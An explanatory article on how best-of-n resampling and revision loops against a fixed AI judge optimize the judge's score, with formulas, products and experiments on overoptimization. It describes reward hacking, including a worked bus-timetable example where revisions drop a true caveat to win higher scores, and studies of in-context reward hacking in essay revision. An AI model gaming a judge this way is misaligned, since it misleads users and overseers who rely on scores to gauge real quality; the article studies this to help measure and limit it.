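# Repeated revision and resampling against a fixed AI judge: optimization pressure without training

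## What is being optimized when no model is trained?

A language model generates text using numerical weights, which its developer adjusts during training and then freezes. In many systems, one trained model then writes a draft, a second model scores or criticises it, and a program requests rewrites or fresh drafts until the score is high enough. This process changes no weights, but over successive rounds the outputs drift towards whatever the second model scores highly, including what it scores highly by mistake.

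The *generator* is the model that writes and revises, and the *judge* is the model that scores, compares or criticises. *True quality* means what the user wants from the output. Experimenters can't observe it directly, so they estimate it with human ratings, an answer key or a fixed program such as a software test suite. Repeated revision and resampling optimize the *judge score*, which stands in for true quality because it is easier to obtain. A procedure's *optimization pressure* is how strongly it shifts outputs towards those the judge scores highly, which is zero for a system that returns its first draft unscored.

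### Drawing many drafts, or rewriting one

*Best-of-n* is the simpler procedure. A program sends the same request to the generator n times, and because the generator picks its words partly at random, n different drafts come back. The judge scores each one and the program keeps the top scorer. For a request $x$, drafts $y_1, \dots, y_n$ and a judge $J$, the output is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{i} J(x, y_i).$$

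The generator receives no scores here, so all the optimization pressure comes from selecting the final output. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n outputs, alongside reinforcement learning, which trains a model against a score. It treated both as ways of optimizing against the same imperfect scorer. For best-of-n, a short formula uses n to calculate how far selection shifts the outputs.

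A *revision loop* works on a single draft. The judge reads draft $y_t$ and returns a critique $c_t$, usually with a score. The generator then receives the request, the draft, the critique and often a history $h_t$ of earlier rounds, and writes the next version:

$$y_{t+1} \sim G(x, y_t, c_t, h_t).$$

$G$ and $J$ are the same functions in round ten as in round one. The rounds change only the text in the generator's context window, which is the stretch of text a model can take into account at once.

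In an invented example, a city planner asks for a short summary of a memo about a new bus timetable. According to the memo, average delay fell during a trial, but the trial ran in the school holidays, when traffic is light. The judge scores confident wording higher. The last column shows the marks given by a reader who knows the memo well.

| Version | Text | Judge score | Informed reader |
|---|---|---|---|
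| First draft | On two routes, average delay fell from nine minutes to seven during a six-week trial. The trial ran in the school holidays, so it is unclear how much the new timetable contributed. | 6 | 7 |
| Revision 1 | Average delay fell from nine minutes to seven in a six-week trial of the new timetable on two routes, though school holidays may explain part of the drop. | 7 | 8 |
| Revision 2 | The new timetable cut average delay on two routes from nine minutes to seven in six weeks. | 8 | 5 |
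| Revision 3 | The new timetable reliably cuts delays by more than a fifth. | 9 | 3 |

Suppose the first critique is "tighten this and sound less tentative", and the first revision improves the text by following it. The only tentative statement left is then a true one about the evidence, and the next revision removes it.

Feedback, memory and selection can each produce this drift alone. The critique explicitly gives the generator a direction. If the judge returned only scores, a generator that remembers the earlier rounds would still see 6, 7 and 8 next to three increasingly bold texts and could continue the pattern. Even if the generator saw neither, and its rewrites came out bolder or more cautious at random, a program that keeps the highest-scoring version would still give the planner a bold one. Hiding the scores from the generator therefore removes only part of the pressure.

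The judge's criteria can also affect the output before the judge has graded anything. In an engineering post on harness design for long-running applications, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described how its engineer put the same four design criteria into the prompts of a generator that built web pages and a judge that graded them. Anthropic reported that even the first pages were noticeably better than those from a generator without the criteria. The phrase "the best designs are museum quality" also pushed the designs towards a particular look that the engineer had not intended.

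### Why the pressure is easy to miss

A training run has a start and an end, and it produces a curve of rising reward and a new version of the model that somebody has to evaluate before release. A revision loop produces a document and a verdict, and whether anyone can reconstruct the steps in between depends on how the developer set it up. LangChain's *Grading rubrics*, the documentation for a widely used toolkit for building AI agents (models that work through many steps with tools such as a browser or a file editor), describes an optional logging function that runs after each verdict. The function is off by default, and a developer who leaves it off must read the event stream or trace the run to see the intermediate verdicts.

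The terminology is also confusing. *Self-Evolving Agents* (Kwatra, Maguranis and colleagues, 2025), a guide for users of OpenAI's tools, refers to "retraining" an agent, although the loop it describes rewrites the agent's prompt.

The final score means something different from an ordinary evaluation score, even though the judge, scale and instructions are the same. Suppose ten drafts are equally good and the judge errs at random by one point, up or down. The error on any single draft is zero on average, but the best-scoring draft of the ten almost always has a score one point too high, because selecting for high scores also selects for upward errors. A *held-out judge*, whose verdicts never reach the generator and never select a draft, avoids this effect because nothing in the loop has searched for its errors. It can still share the first judge's weaknesses.

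### Reward hacking and overoptimization

According to Goodhart's law, when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Two narrower terms apply within a loop. *Reward hacking* is raising the judge score in ways that leave true quality unchanged or lower. *Overoptimization* is optimizing the judge score past the point where true quality stops rising. In the bus example, true quality stops rising at revision 1, so all later revisions are overoptimization, and dropping the caveat about the holidays is reward hacking.

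The formal work on reward hacking comes from reinforcement learning. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a stand-in score "unhackable" if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. If every possible way of behaving is open to the system, the only unhackable scores are those that rank behaviours exactly as the true reward does and constant scores, which can't rank anything. So in principle there is always some way to raise an imperfect judge's score while lowering quality. The theorem doesn't show how soon a loop of three or ten rounds will find one, which has to be tested by experiment.

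In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) argue that reward hacking can happen without any change to a model's weights, because it requires optimization against an imperfect proxy, which a revision loop provides. In their essay-editing experiment, judge scores and human scores diverged. This is now usually called *in-context reward hacking*. *COBALT* (2026), a paper on models that write code over several turns, extends the concept to loops where the faulty feedback comes from incorrect software tests. In these loops, the model has to keep a correct program when changing it to pass the tests would break it.

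### What the loop revises, and what the judge is for

Many loops revise an *answer*, such as a summary, an essay or a solution to a maths problem. If the judge's errors lead to bad revisions, the harm is limited to that answer.

A loop can also revise a *prompt*, the standing instructions a model follows for every later request. The agent built by Kwatra and colleagues summarises sections of a pharmaceutical filing. Four graders score each summary: two small programs that check for chemical names and for length, a measure of similarity to the source text, and a language model that follows a rubric (a written list of scoring criteria). If the scores are poor, another model call rewrites the summariser's prompt. The loop ends when the combined score passes a threshold, 0.8 in their example, or when it reaches a maximum number of retries, say ten, and alerts engineers. The winning prompt then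 replaces the old one. Prompt revision is the closest of these cases to training because a mistake by the judge affects every summary the agent writes afterwards.

The third object is an agent's *work product*, such as a spreadsheet, a code base or a running application. It is usually too big for the judge to take in at once, so the judge's verdict depends heavily on what it can open and test. In Anthropic's harness, the judge clicked through the finished application in a browser as a user would, but still missed some bugs in deeply nested features.

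One of a judge's jobs is to *select* among existing drafts. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (Tomihari and Ichikawa, 2026) describes the limit of selection. If no draft in the pool is correct, even a perfect judge returns a wrong one. The accuracy of any method that only selects is therefore at most the share of tasks for which the pool contains a correct draft. A better judge gets closer to that bound, but no judge can raise it by selecting. The fraction of the available gain that a judge captures is its *recovery*.

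Feedback can produce a better draft than any in the starting pool, because it leads to new drafts. In Tomihari and Ichikawa's method, the judge first checks a small pool of drafts (five for a coding problem, three for a reasoning problem) against a fixed list of criteria. If every draft scores poorly, or too many checks remain unresolved, the generator writes three more: a repair of the judge's top choice, a repair of the runner-up, and a new solution from scratch that takes account of how the top choice might have failed. The judge then chooses again, and the original top choice remains a candidate. The same model performs every role. Across two models and eight benchmarks, this method beat plain selection in nine of sixteen settings, tied in four and lost in three. The largest gain was about four percentage points, on a set of graduate-level science questions. The method also solved some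 programming problems for which every draft in the starting pool was wrong, which selection alone could not have done.

The drawback of this extra reach is that the second choice uses the same criteria that shaped the new drafts, so an error in the criteria affects both the writing and the choosing. Tomihari and Ichikawa partly guard against this by telling the generator to re-examine each reported problem and ignore feedback it cannot support. For code, they also require new drafts to compile and pass the public tests.

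The judge's remaining job is to decide when to stop. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a /goal command that lets the user set a stopping condition, such as "all tests pass". After each turn, a small, fast model reads the conversation and checks whether the condition holds. If it doesn't, the agent continues, using the small model's reason as guidance. According to Anthropic's documentation, this judge doesn't run commands or open files, so it can assess only what the agent has put into the conversation. Anthropic therefore advises users to choose conditions that the agent's own output can demonstrate.

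A loop that ends at the first acceptance returns only drafts the judge accepts, so the stopping rule is a form of selection. The judge's *false-positive rate*, the share of wrong or bad outputs that it accepts, therefore matters here. It gives resampling until acceptance a *precision ceiling*, a maximum success rate that more attempts cannot raise. Nowicki and Bhat (2026) point out in *Outcomes*, a worked guide from Anthropic, that the two kinds of error have different consequences, since an over-strict judge adds an extra round, whereas an over-lenient one ends the run with the bad version still in place.

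### From Self-Refine to current products

This line of work usually starts from *Self-Refine*, by Madaan and colleagues (2023), in which one model wrote an output, commented on it and revised it using those comments, with no additional training. The seven tasks ranged from dialogue responses to mathematical reasoning. Compared with asking the same model once, the procedure gained between 5 and 40 percentage points with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and up to 13 points on code generation with Codex, an early coding model. Those models are several generations old and the figures are dated, but the design is still used. Anthropic's *Evaluator optimizer* (2024) presented a version with separate model calls for writing and judging, and recommended it where the evaluation criteria are clear and feedback demonstrably improves the model's answers.

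By 2026 developers no longer had to build the loop themselves. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* documents a beta feature that attaches a judge to an agent's session. The user describes the task and supplies a rubric. The platform sets up a grader with a separate context window, so that the agent's reasoning does not influence it. The grader scores each criterion separately and sends the agent an explanation of what failed for the next round. The run ends when the grader finds the rubric satisfied, the rounds run out, the rubric turns out not to fit the task, or the user interrupts. The default is three rounds and the maximum is twenty.

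Nowicki and Bhat's guide describes one such run. The task was a one-page brief on the economics of fast charging for electric cars, with seven topics to cover and at most six sources. The first draft passed on five topics. The grader rejected it because it gave no figure for demand charges, the fees that utilities levy on peak power use, and because it took a charging company's net loss from a news site instead of the company's annual or quarterly report, as the rubric required. The agent added the figure and took the loss from a press release that the company had filed with the securities regulator, but the grader rejected that source too. The third version cited the annual report and passed, about thirteen minutes after the run began.

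That brief got better by the planner's standard or anyone else's, because the rubric set criteria that the grader could check by opening a page. Nowicki and Bhat warn that a grader's default failure is to approve everything, and that a vague rubric lets it confirm that a topic appears without opening any source. They also advise users to anticipate the writer's shortcuts, for instance by forbidding it to replace a dead link with a copy from another site. Their grader is the same model as the writer, given a fresh context, so it doesn't see the writer's reasoning but still shares any blind spots the model has.

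LangChain's equivalent, RubricMiddleware, is also in beta and also stops after three rounds unless the developer chooses another number. The difference is that its grader sees only the transcript of the agent's work unless the developer gives it tools for running tests or reading files. LangChain notes that the grader is often a smaller or cheaper model than the one doing the work, which means that a weaker model often decides whether the work is accepted.

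In other systems, whoever sets up the loop decides whether to cap it. Google's *Class LoopAgent* describes a component that repeats a series of agents until one of them stops the loop, or until it reaches a maximum number of rounds if the developer has set one. The /goal command has no fixed turn limit either. Users can add one to the condition ("or stop after 20 turns"), and the small model then judges from the conversation whether that clause has been met too. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) recommends explicit caps and gives five tries as an example.

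| Loop | What it revises | Judge | Limit on rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Outcomes | an agent's files | grader with its own context window | 3 by default, 20 at most |
| LangChain's RubricMiddleware | an agent's output | grader that reads the transcript | 3 by default, any positive whole number |
| Anthropic's /goal | work in a coding session | small model that reads the conversation | none unless the user writes one |
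| Google's LoopAgent | whatever its sub-agents produce | any sub-agent that can end the loop | none unless the developer sets one |
| Prompt loop of Kwatra and colleagues | a prompt | three fixed measures and a language model | 10 retries in the example |

People accept the extra cost because these loops often work. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reported that Outcomes raised task success by up to 10 points over an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. On internal benchmarks for generating files, success rose by 8.4% for Word documents and 10.1% for PowerPoint slides. Anthropic did not explain there who or what judged whether a task had succeeded. If it was a grader much like the one inside the loop, the gains would be weaker evidence than if people had judged the results.

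The harness experiment comes closer to direct inspection. A single agent, given a one-sentence request for a tool to make retro video games, built an application whose games did not respond to the controls. The version with a planner and a judge cost more than twenty times as much, and its games were playable. The comparison cannot separate the judge's contribution from the planner's, and it rests on one engineer's impressions of one application. In the web design runs, which lasted 5 to 15 rounds, the same engineer found later versions generally better but regularly preferred a middle version to the last one.

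*AgentV-RL* (2026) trained a judge that uses tools to work through solutions, and found that most of the improvement from the judge's critiques came in the first one or two rounds of revision. After that, accuracy held steady or fell slightly, but it degraded with one of the weaker judges in the comparison.

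## How hard does choosing the best of n drafts press on a judge's errors?

Best-of-n is the easiest search against a judge to analyse because the drafts are independent and the judge's scores are used only once, at the end. Simple formulas give the share of the winning score that is error and how far selection moves the output from the generator's usual writing. It is harder to determine whether a larger n eventually makes the output worse, and the answer depends mostly on the few drafts the judge ranks highest.

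### The winner's curse

Best-of-n tends to pick drafts that the judge has overrated. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls this the *winner's curse*. The term comes from auctions where nobody knows exactly what the item is worth. The highest bidder is usually someone who overestimated its value, and so tends to overpay.

A small model shows the size of the effect. Suppose a draft has true quality $q$ and the judge gives it a score of $j = q + e$, where $e$ is the judge's error. Suppose also that $q$ and $e$ are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A draft of quality 1 is then one standard deviation better than the generator's average draft.

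The largest of n standard normal values is on average about 1.03 for n = 4, 1.77 for n = 16 and 2.51 for n = 100. Judge scores spread more widely than quality, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the winning score is on average $\sqrt{2}$ times those values. To see how much of it is real, note that $q$ and $e$ have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way. On average, each must therefore make up half of any given score:

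$$E[q \mid j] = E[e \mid j] = \frac{j}{2}.$$

| Drafts | Winner's judge score | Winner's true quality | Quality with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |

Half of the winner's apparent gain is error, whatever the value of n, so someone who saw only the scores would think the improvement was twice as large as it was. The gap between score and quality widens from 0.73 to 1.77 as n goes from 4 to 100, while recovery stays at 71%.

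The even split comes from giving quality and error the same spread. The real share of the gain is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and error. If the standard deviation of quality across drafts is half that of the judge's error, 20% of the gain is real. The real share is therefore smallest when a generator's drafts are all about equally good.

In this model, the gap between score and quality grows as n increases, but expected quality never falls. Expected quality is half the score, so the best-scoring of a million drafts would be better, on average, than the best-scoring of a hundred. Quality can fall only if, over some range of scores, a higher score goes with lower expected quality.

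Rare, large errors are enough to make expected quality fall as the number of drafts grows, even while the winner's judge score keeps rising. Suppose, in the same model, that one draft in a thousand has a feature that makes the judge add ten points regardless of quality. With 100 drafts, there is about a 10% chance that the pool contains such a draft, and the winner's expected quality is 1.6, slightly below the 1.77 in the table. With 1,000 drafts, the chance is 63% and expected quality drops to about 1.0, then to about 0.6 at 3,000 drafts. At 10,000, the pool holds around ten of these overrated drafts and the judge picks the one it scores highest, so expected quality recovers to about 1.1.

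### How far selection moves the output

To compare different values of n, researchers usually measure how much selection changes the distribution of outputs. The standard measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. If $\pi(y)$ is the chance that the generator writes text $y$ in a single draft and $\pi_n(y)$ is the chance that best-of-n returns it, the KL divergence is

$$D = \sum_y \pi_n(y) \log \frac{\pi_n(y)}{\pi(y)}.$$

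This is the logarithm of the ratio between a text's probability under best-of-n and its probability as a single draft, averaged over the texts that best-of-n returns. It is zero when selection changes nothing. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*.

For best-of-n the sum has a simple solution, because only a draft's rank matters. Let $u$ be the share of the generator's possible drafts that the judge scores lower than this one. For a single draft, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The winner of n drafts ranks below $u$ only if all n do, which has probability $u^n$, so the winner's rank has density $nu^{n-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the winners gives

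$$D = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The KL divergence between the best of n drafts and a single draft is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.62 for n = 100. Once n is large, each doubling adds about 0.69 nats, so each equal increase in pressure requires more additional drafts than the last.

The formula is exact if no text can come up twice and the judge never gives two drafts the same score. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that otherwise it is only an upper bound, although earlier papers had treated it as an equality. If no text has a probability above $\delta$, the formula overshoots by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. This error is negligible for a draft of several paragraphs, where $\delta$ is tiny, but it can be large for short answers. In one of the paper's examples, the generator answers 0 or 1 with equal probability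 and the scorer prefers 1. Selection can at most make 1 certain, which is a shift of log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many answers the program draws. The formula gives 3.62 nats for a hundred draws and grows without limit as the number of draws increases.

Tied scores have a similar effect, and a language model that scores drafts out of ten produces many ties. Suppose it gives its top score to one draft in ten and the program breaks ties at random. Even a very large n can only restrict the output to that top tenth, a shift of log 10, or 2.30 nats. Coarse scores therefore limit the pressure, but they also keep the judge from distinguishing between its best drafts.

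Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that if quality is normally distributed, selection that shifts the distribution of drafts by a KL divergence of $D$ nats can raise average quality by at most $\sqrt{2D}$ standard deviations. For 4, 16 and 100 drafts, the bound is 1.13, 1.92 and 2.69, not far above the 1.03, 1.77 and 2.51 that a perfect judge achieves in the table.

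However, the formula depends only on n, so sixteen drafts produce the same 1.84 nats whether the judge is excellent or scores at random (provided it gives each text a fixed score). Beirami and colleagues also show that the winner of n drafts outscores a fresh draft with a probability of at most n/(n+1), or 94% for n = 16, and this bound doesn't depend on the judge's quality either. That comparison uses the judge's own scores, so selection automatically produces a high win rate against single drafts.

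### Experiments in which quality fell

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how judge score relates to true quality, using models from the GPT-3 family that are now several generations old. Human ratings for so many drafts would have cost too much, so they defined true quality as the score from a large *reward model*, a language model trained to score answers by how much people would prefer them. The judges were smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, trained on the large model's labels.

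Under best-of-n, true quality first rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain over a single draft followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss. Both varied smoothly with the size of the judge, and larger judges had a smaller $\beta$. The researchers chose this formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 drafts, then tested it on up to 60,000, or about 10 nats, and found that it still fitted.

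According to the formula, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If quality peaked at 16 drafts, it would take about 4,200 drafts to cancel the gain. Independent sampling moves past the peak slowly because the optimization pressure grows only with the logarithm of n.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall to drafts unlike those the judge was trained on. With ordinary noise, as in the bell-curve model above, quality would keep rising for ever, so they argue that the observed decline must come from another kind of error. In their example, a judge trained on data where longer answers are better may learn that longer is always better, and selection then picks answers so long that the extra length no longer helps. A generator with five times as many parameters gained less from selection,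 but, surprisingly, its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The rise-and-fall shape is more likely to carry over to current systems than the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The judges in these experiments were small models trained only to score, whereas most loops today use a large general-purpose model prompted with written criteria. A model also stood in for people, so the experiments could not detect any mistake that model shared with the judges.

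Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model defined true quality, and judges with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from it. Best-of-n then chose among up to 8,192 drafts for each of 128 requests. They trained the judges on 600 to 300,000 pairwise comparisons and recorded the highest true quality that best-of-n reached at any n.

That peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a quantity that rises by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest judge, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well (explaining 99.0% of the variation, against 99.2%), so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. The trend held when the researchers randomly flipped a third of the training labels. In their theoretical model, the maximum KL divergence that still improves the output also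 grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Beyond that point, the judge lacks the information to guide further improvement.

### Does quality have to fall eventually?

Khalaf and colleagues offer a general theorem under the title "Inevitability of Reward Hacking". Let $r(u)$ be the true quality of a draft at judge rank $u$. Since the winner's rank has density $nu^{n-1}$, expected quality is

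$$f(n) = \int_0^1 r(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du.$$

According to the theorem, if true quality is bounded and never negative, $f$ either moves in only one direction or has exactly one turning point. Which one happens depends on whether quality rises or falls with rank at each end of the ranking.

| Regime | Quality near the lowest ranks | Quality near the highest ranks | Expected quality as n grows |
|---|---|---|---|
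| Monotonic improvement | rises with rank | rises with rank | rises |
| Reward hacking | rises with rank | falls with rank | rises, then falls |
| "Reward grokking" | falls with rank | rises with rank | falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | falls with rank | falls with rank | falls |

In their example of the second regime, quality rises with judge rank up to about the 92nd percentile, then falls to zero at the very top. On a scale where the best possible draft scores 1, a single draft averages 0.19. Expected quality reaches 0.68 with 12 or 13 drafts but falls to 0.27 with 100.

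"Inevitability" overstates this result, because steady improvement is one of the four regimes. Whether a given judge falls in that regime depends on the true quality of the drafts it ranks highest, which the theorem does not determine.

The claim of a single turning point is also wrong as stated. Suppose true quality is 0 in the bottom half of the judge's ranking, 1 from the 50th to the 90th percentile, 0 from the 90th to the 99th, and 1 above the 99th. This example meets every condition of the theorem. Yet expected quality rises from 0.41 with one draft to 0.63 with three, falls to 0.29 with 25, then recovers to 0.63 with 100 and approaches 1 as n grows. The judge that occasionally adds ten points produces much the same pattern.

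One step of the proof misapplies a theorem of Karlin's, which limits how often the average of a *fixed* function of rank can change sign as n varies. Khalaf and colleagues apply it to the product of true quality and a term that depends on n, so the function is different at each n and the theorem doesn't cover it.

A weaker version does hold for best-of-n. If true quality turns at most once as judge rank rises, then true quality minus any constant $c$ changes sign at most twice. This difference does not depend on n, so by Karlin's theorem $f(n) - c$ also changes sign at most twice, and $f$ therefore has at most one turning point. The single peak depends on assuming that the judge goes wrong in one stretch at the top of its ranking. A judge with several separate weaknesses can produce several peaks, so anyone who sets n by stopping at the first decline may miss a higher peak.

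The regime table also needs care because the slope at the bottom of the ranking governs what happens as n approaches zero, and no program can draw fewer than one draft. For example, if $r(u) = u(1-u)^3$, quality peaks a quarter of the way up the ranking, and the table predicts that expected quality rises and then falls as n grows. But the rise lies entirely below n = 1. Expected quality is 0.050 with one draft and 0.033 with two, so any selection lowers it.

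Khalaf and colleagues did observe the rise and fall in experiments with deliberately weak judges. A generator with 1.4 billion parameters wrote 12,600 answers to each of 800 requests, and much smaller reward models judged them. In a separate test with 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, they reversed the judge's preferences among only the highest-scoring summaries. Even when they reversed just the top 5%, expected quality eventually fell.

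### Judges that only accept or reject

Many loops stop at the first draft the judge accepts instead of ranking several. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out that a program can in principle keep regenerating solutions until one is correct, but software tests and language-model judges both accept some wrong ones.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the success rate. Let $p$ be the probability that a draft is correct. The judge accepts a correct draft with probability $\tau$, its true-positive rate, and a wrong one with probability $f$, its false-positive rate. The probability that a draft is both correct and accepted is $a = \tau p$, and the probability that it is accepted, whether correct or not, is $s = \tau p + f(1-p)$.

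The program succeeds on try $k$ if the judge rejected all the earlier drafts and this one is both correct and accepted, which has probability $(1-s)^{k-1}a$. Adding this up over N tries gives

$$\text{success after } N \text{ tries} = \frac{a}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^N\right).$$

The bracket is the chance that the judge accepts a draft within N tries. As N grows, it approaches 1, so the success rate approaches the precision ceiling $a/s$, the share of accepted drafts that are correct.

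If a generator is right 30% of the time and a judge accepts 90% of correct drafts and 20% of wrong ones, then $a$ is 0.27, $s$ is 0.41 and the ceiling is about 66%. Five tries give 61%, and ten come within half a percentage point of the ceiling. Ten drafts would include a correct one 97% of the time, but the program often stops at a wrong draft before reaching it.

Reducing false acceptances raises the ceiling far more than reducing false rejections. If the judge accepted 10% of wrong drafts instead of 20%, the ceiling would be 79%. If it accepted every correct draft but still accepted 20% of wrong ones, the ceiling would be only 68%.

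The ceiling is lower when tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose the 30% is an average over equal numbers of easy tasks, where 55% of drafts are right, and hard tasks, where 5% are. The same judge then has a ceiling of 85% on the easy tasks and 19% on the hard ones, or 52% overall. Nearly every draft for the hard tasks is wrong, so most of the ones the judge accepts are wrong too.

Real tasks are uneven in this way. Iyengar reports that the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved problems from a mathematics benchmark on 27% of tries, on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would include a correct answer for 96% of them. The measured figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

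Picking the top-scoring draft instead of the first accepted one changes the limit that the success rate approaches as N grows. The winner comes from ever higher in the judge's ranking, so the limit is the share of correct drafts at the very top. Suppose the same judge gives its highest score to one draft in a hundred. In one version, 20% of those drafts are correct, and in the other, 95% are. The remaining accepted drafts make up the difference, so the overall acceptance rates are the same in both versions.

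| Tries | First accepted draft | Top score, top mark 20% correct | Top score, top mark 95% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 66% | 62% | 68% |
| 100 | 66% | 37% | 84% |
| No limit | 66% | 20% | 95% |

If the program stops at the first accepted draft, allowing more tries never makes the result worse, because the program doesn't search among the accepted drafts. Picking the highest-scoring draft can do much better or much worse, and the judge's average error rates don't predict which. An evaluation that samples a few hundred ordinary drafts would include only a few with the top score, but the outcome at large n depends on drafts like those.

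### A dispute over whether best-of-n is a good method

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) asked how much true quality any method could guarantee by drawing drafts and scoring them with an imperfect judge. They assumed that the judge's mean squared error on the generator's ordinary drafts is known and small.

A small average error gives limited protection, because selection favors high-scoring drafts that may be too rare to affect the average much. The judge that adds ten points to one draft in a thousand has a mean squared error of 1.1, against 1.0 without the flaw, and few evaluations would detect the difference. But when that judge picks the best of 1,000 drafts, the flaw decides the winner most of the time.

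Their results also depend on *coverage*, or how readily the generator produces the answers an ideal writer would give. When coverage is poor, a program has to look for good drafts among rare ones, where the judge's average error is least informative. Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case every method falls short of the ideal by at least a quarter of $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, where $\varepsilon^2$ is the mean squared error and $C$ grows as coverage gets worse. If $C$ is 16 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall is at least 0.1.

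Best-of-n can match this limit if n is well chosen and no good answer is too rare among the generator's drafts. If good answers are common enough only on average, with some very rare, its guarantee is weaker than the best possible. In both cases, quality falls once n passes a threshold. In an experiment on grade-school math problems, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of drafts grew, while the judge's scores kept rising.

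InferenceTimePessimism, a proposed alternative to best-of-n, also draws many drafts but limits how far a high score can move the output from the generator's usual writing. Its guarantee doesn't deteriorate as the number of drafts grows, though someone still has to set the strength of the limit.

Sriraman and Block (2026), one of whom also worked on the earlier analysis, replied to it in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They note that a well-tuned best-of-n mostly did better in practice than the more elaborate method, and they argue that the earlier analysis measured the wrong thing. For a conversation or a piece of creative writing, nobody observes true quality as a number. People say which of two answers they prefer, so the natural measure is the *win rate*, the share of comparisons that the chosen answer wins. They likewise measure the judge's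 error as the share of pairs on which it disagrees with the true preference.

By this standard, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any method that draws and scores drafts, apart from a logarithmic factor, while the pessimistic method can do much worse. Sriraman and Block explain that the two analyses differ because the hard cases for expected quality involve rare outputs of extreme value. Every comparison counts the same in a win rate, so these outputs barely affect it.

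That is also why the reply calls for caution. Suppose a selected answer is slightly better than the alternative 99 times out of 100 and disastrously wrong once. Its win rate is 99%, but its average quality could be lower than the alternative's. Win rate suits choices of tone or style, where a bad answer does little harm. Expected quality is the better guide for a medical summary or a change to live software, where the size of the worst errors matters. For answers that are either right or wrong, the two measures agree, and both papers agree that best-of-n is close to optimal if n is well chosen.

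Neither analysis supports drawing as many drafts as the budget allows. Sriraman and Block prove a bound for best-of-n in which the part due to judge error grows roughly in proportion to n. For large n, they suggest picking at random from a fixed top fraction of the drafts instead of always taking the highest scorer. Extra drafts then make the estimate of that top fraction more accurate without pushing the choice toward more extreme scores.

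### Why these formulas do not cover revision

All of these results rely on independent drafts from an unchanging source. Best-of-n can therefore make no text more than n times as likely as it was in a single draft, a limit that Sriraman and Block use in their proof. If a flaw that fools the judge appears in one draft in 10,000, best-of-16 returns a draft with that flaw at most 16 times in 10,000.

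A revision loop has no such limit. In the bus timetable example, the generator might write "reliably cuts delays by more than a fifth" in only one of 10,000 first drafts. After a critique asks for a more confident tone, that wording could become the most likely revision, because the critique steers the generator toward it rather than leaving it to chance.

Each revision starts from the previous version, so changes can accumulate. Three rounds of revision are therefore not comparable to best-of-3, and putting the number of rounds into the best-of-$n$ formula, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, gives a meaningless number.

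Measuring the KL divergence of a loop directly would not solve the problem. Gao and colleagues compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning, in which, as in a loop, each step starts from the result of the last. KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps in reinforcement learning, whereas it grew with the logarithm of n in best-of-n. Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence to reach the same quality or do the same damage. They concluded that KL divergence shouldn't be used to compare different kinds of search. Some changes, such as reformatting a whole document, move the output a long way without affecting the score, while a small, well-aimed change can matter a great deal.

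The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted true quality against the judge score itself. A revision loop allows the same comparison if someone measures true quality after every round.

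## Do scores rise in revision loops while people see no improvement?

In the best-known experiment on this question, scores from a GPT-3.5 judge rose while people saw no improvement, but the pattern held only partly with GPT-4. Jane Pan and colleagues had a model revise essays on a judge's advice and paid people to grade every version as a measure of its true quality. In one of the experiment's controls, the judge's scores went wrong mainly when it could see the conversation that had produced the essay. This suggests that access to the conversation caused the gap, rather than revisions becoming better at fooling a fixed judge.

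### Five revisions of a college essay

The starting texts were 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. The same model acted as both author and judge, with different instructions for each role. One series of runs used GPT-3.5 and another used GPT-4. In each round the judge gave written feedback and scores, and the author rewrote the essay. Every new version replaced the old one, whether or not it scored higher.

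The rubric had four items, each marked from 1 to 10: conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth (how original and well developed the ideas are), details (how vivid the description is) and style (the writer's voice). It ended with an overall mark. The author, the judge and the human graders all used this rubric, so the judge's marks and the human graders' marks were meant to measure the same qualities.

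Each run lasted five revisions. The researchers also varied whether the author and the judge could each see one previous round or three. This made four settings, which gave 92 runs and 460 revised essays per model.

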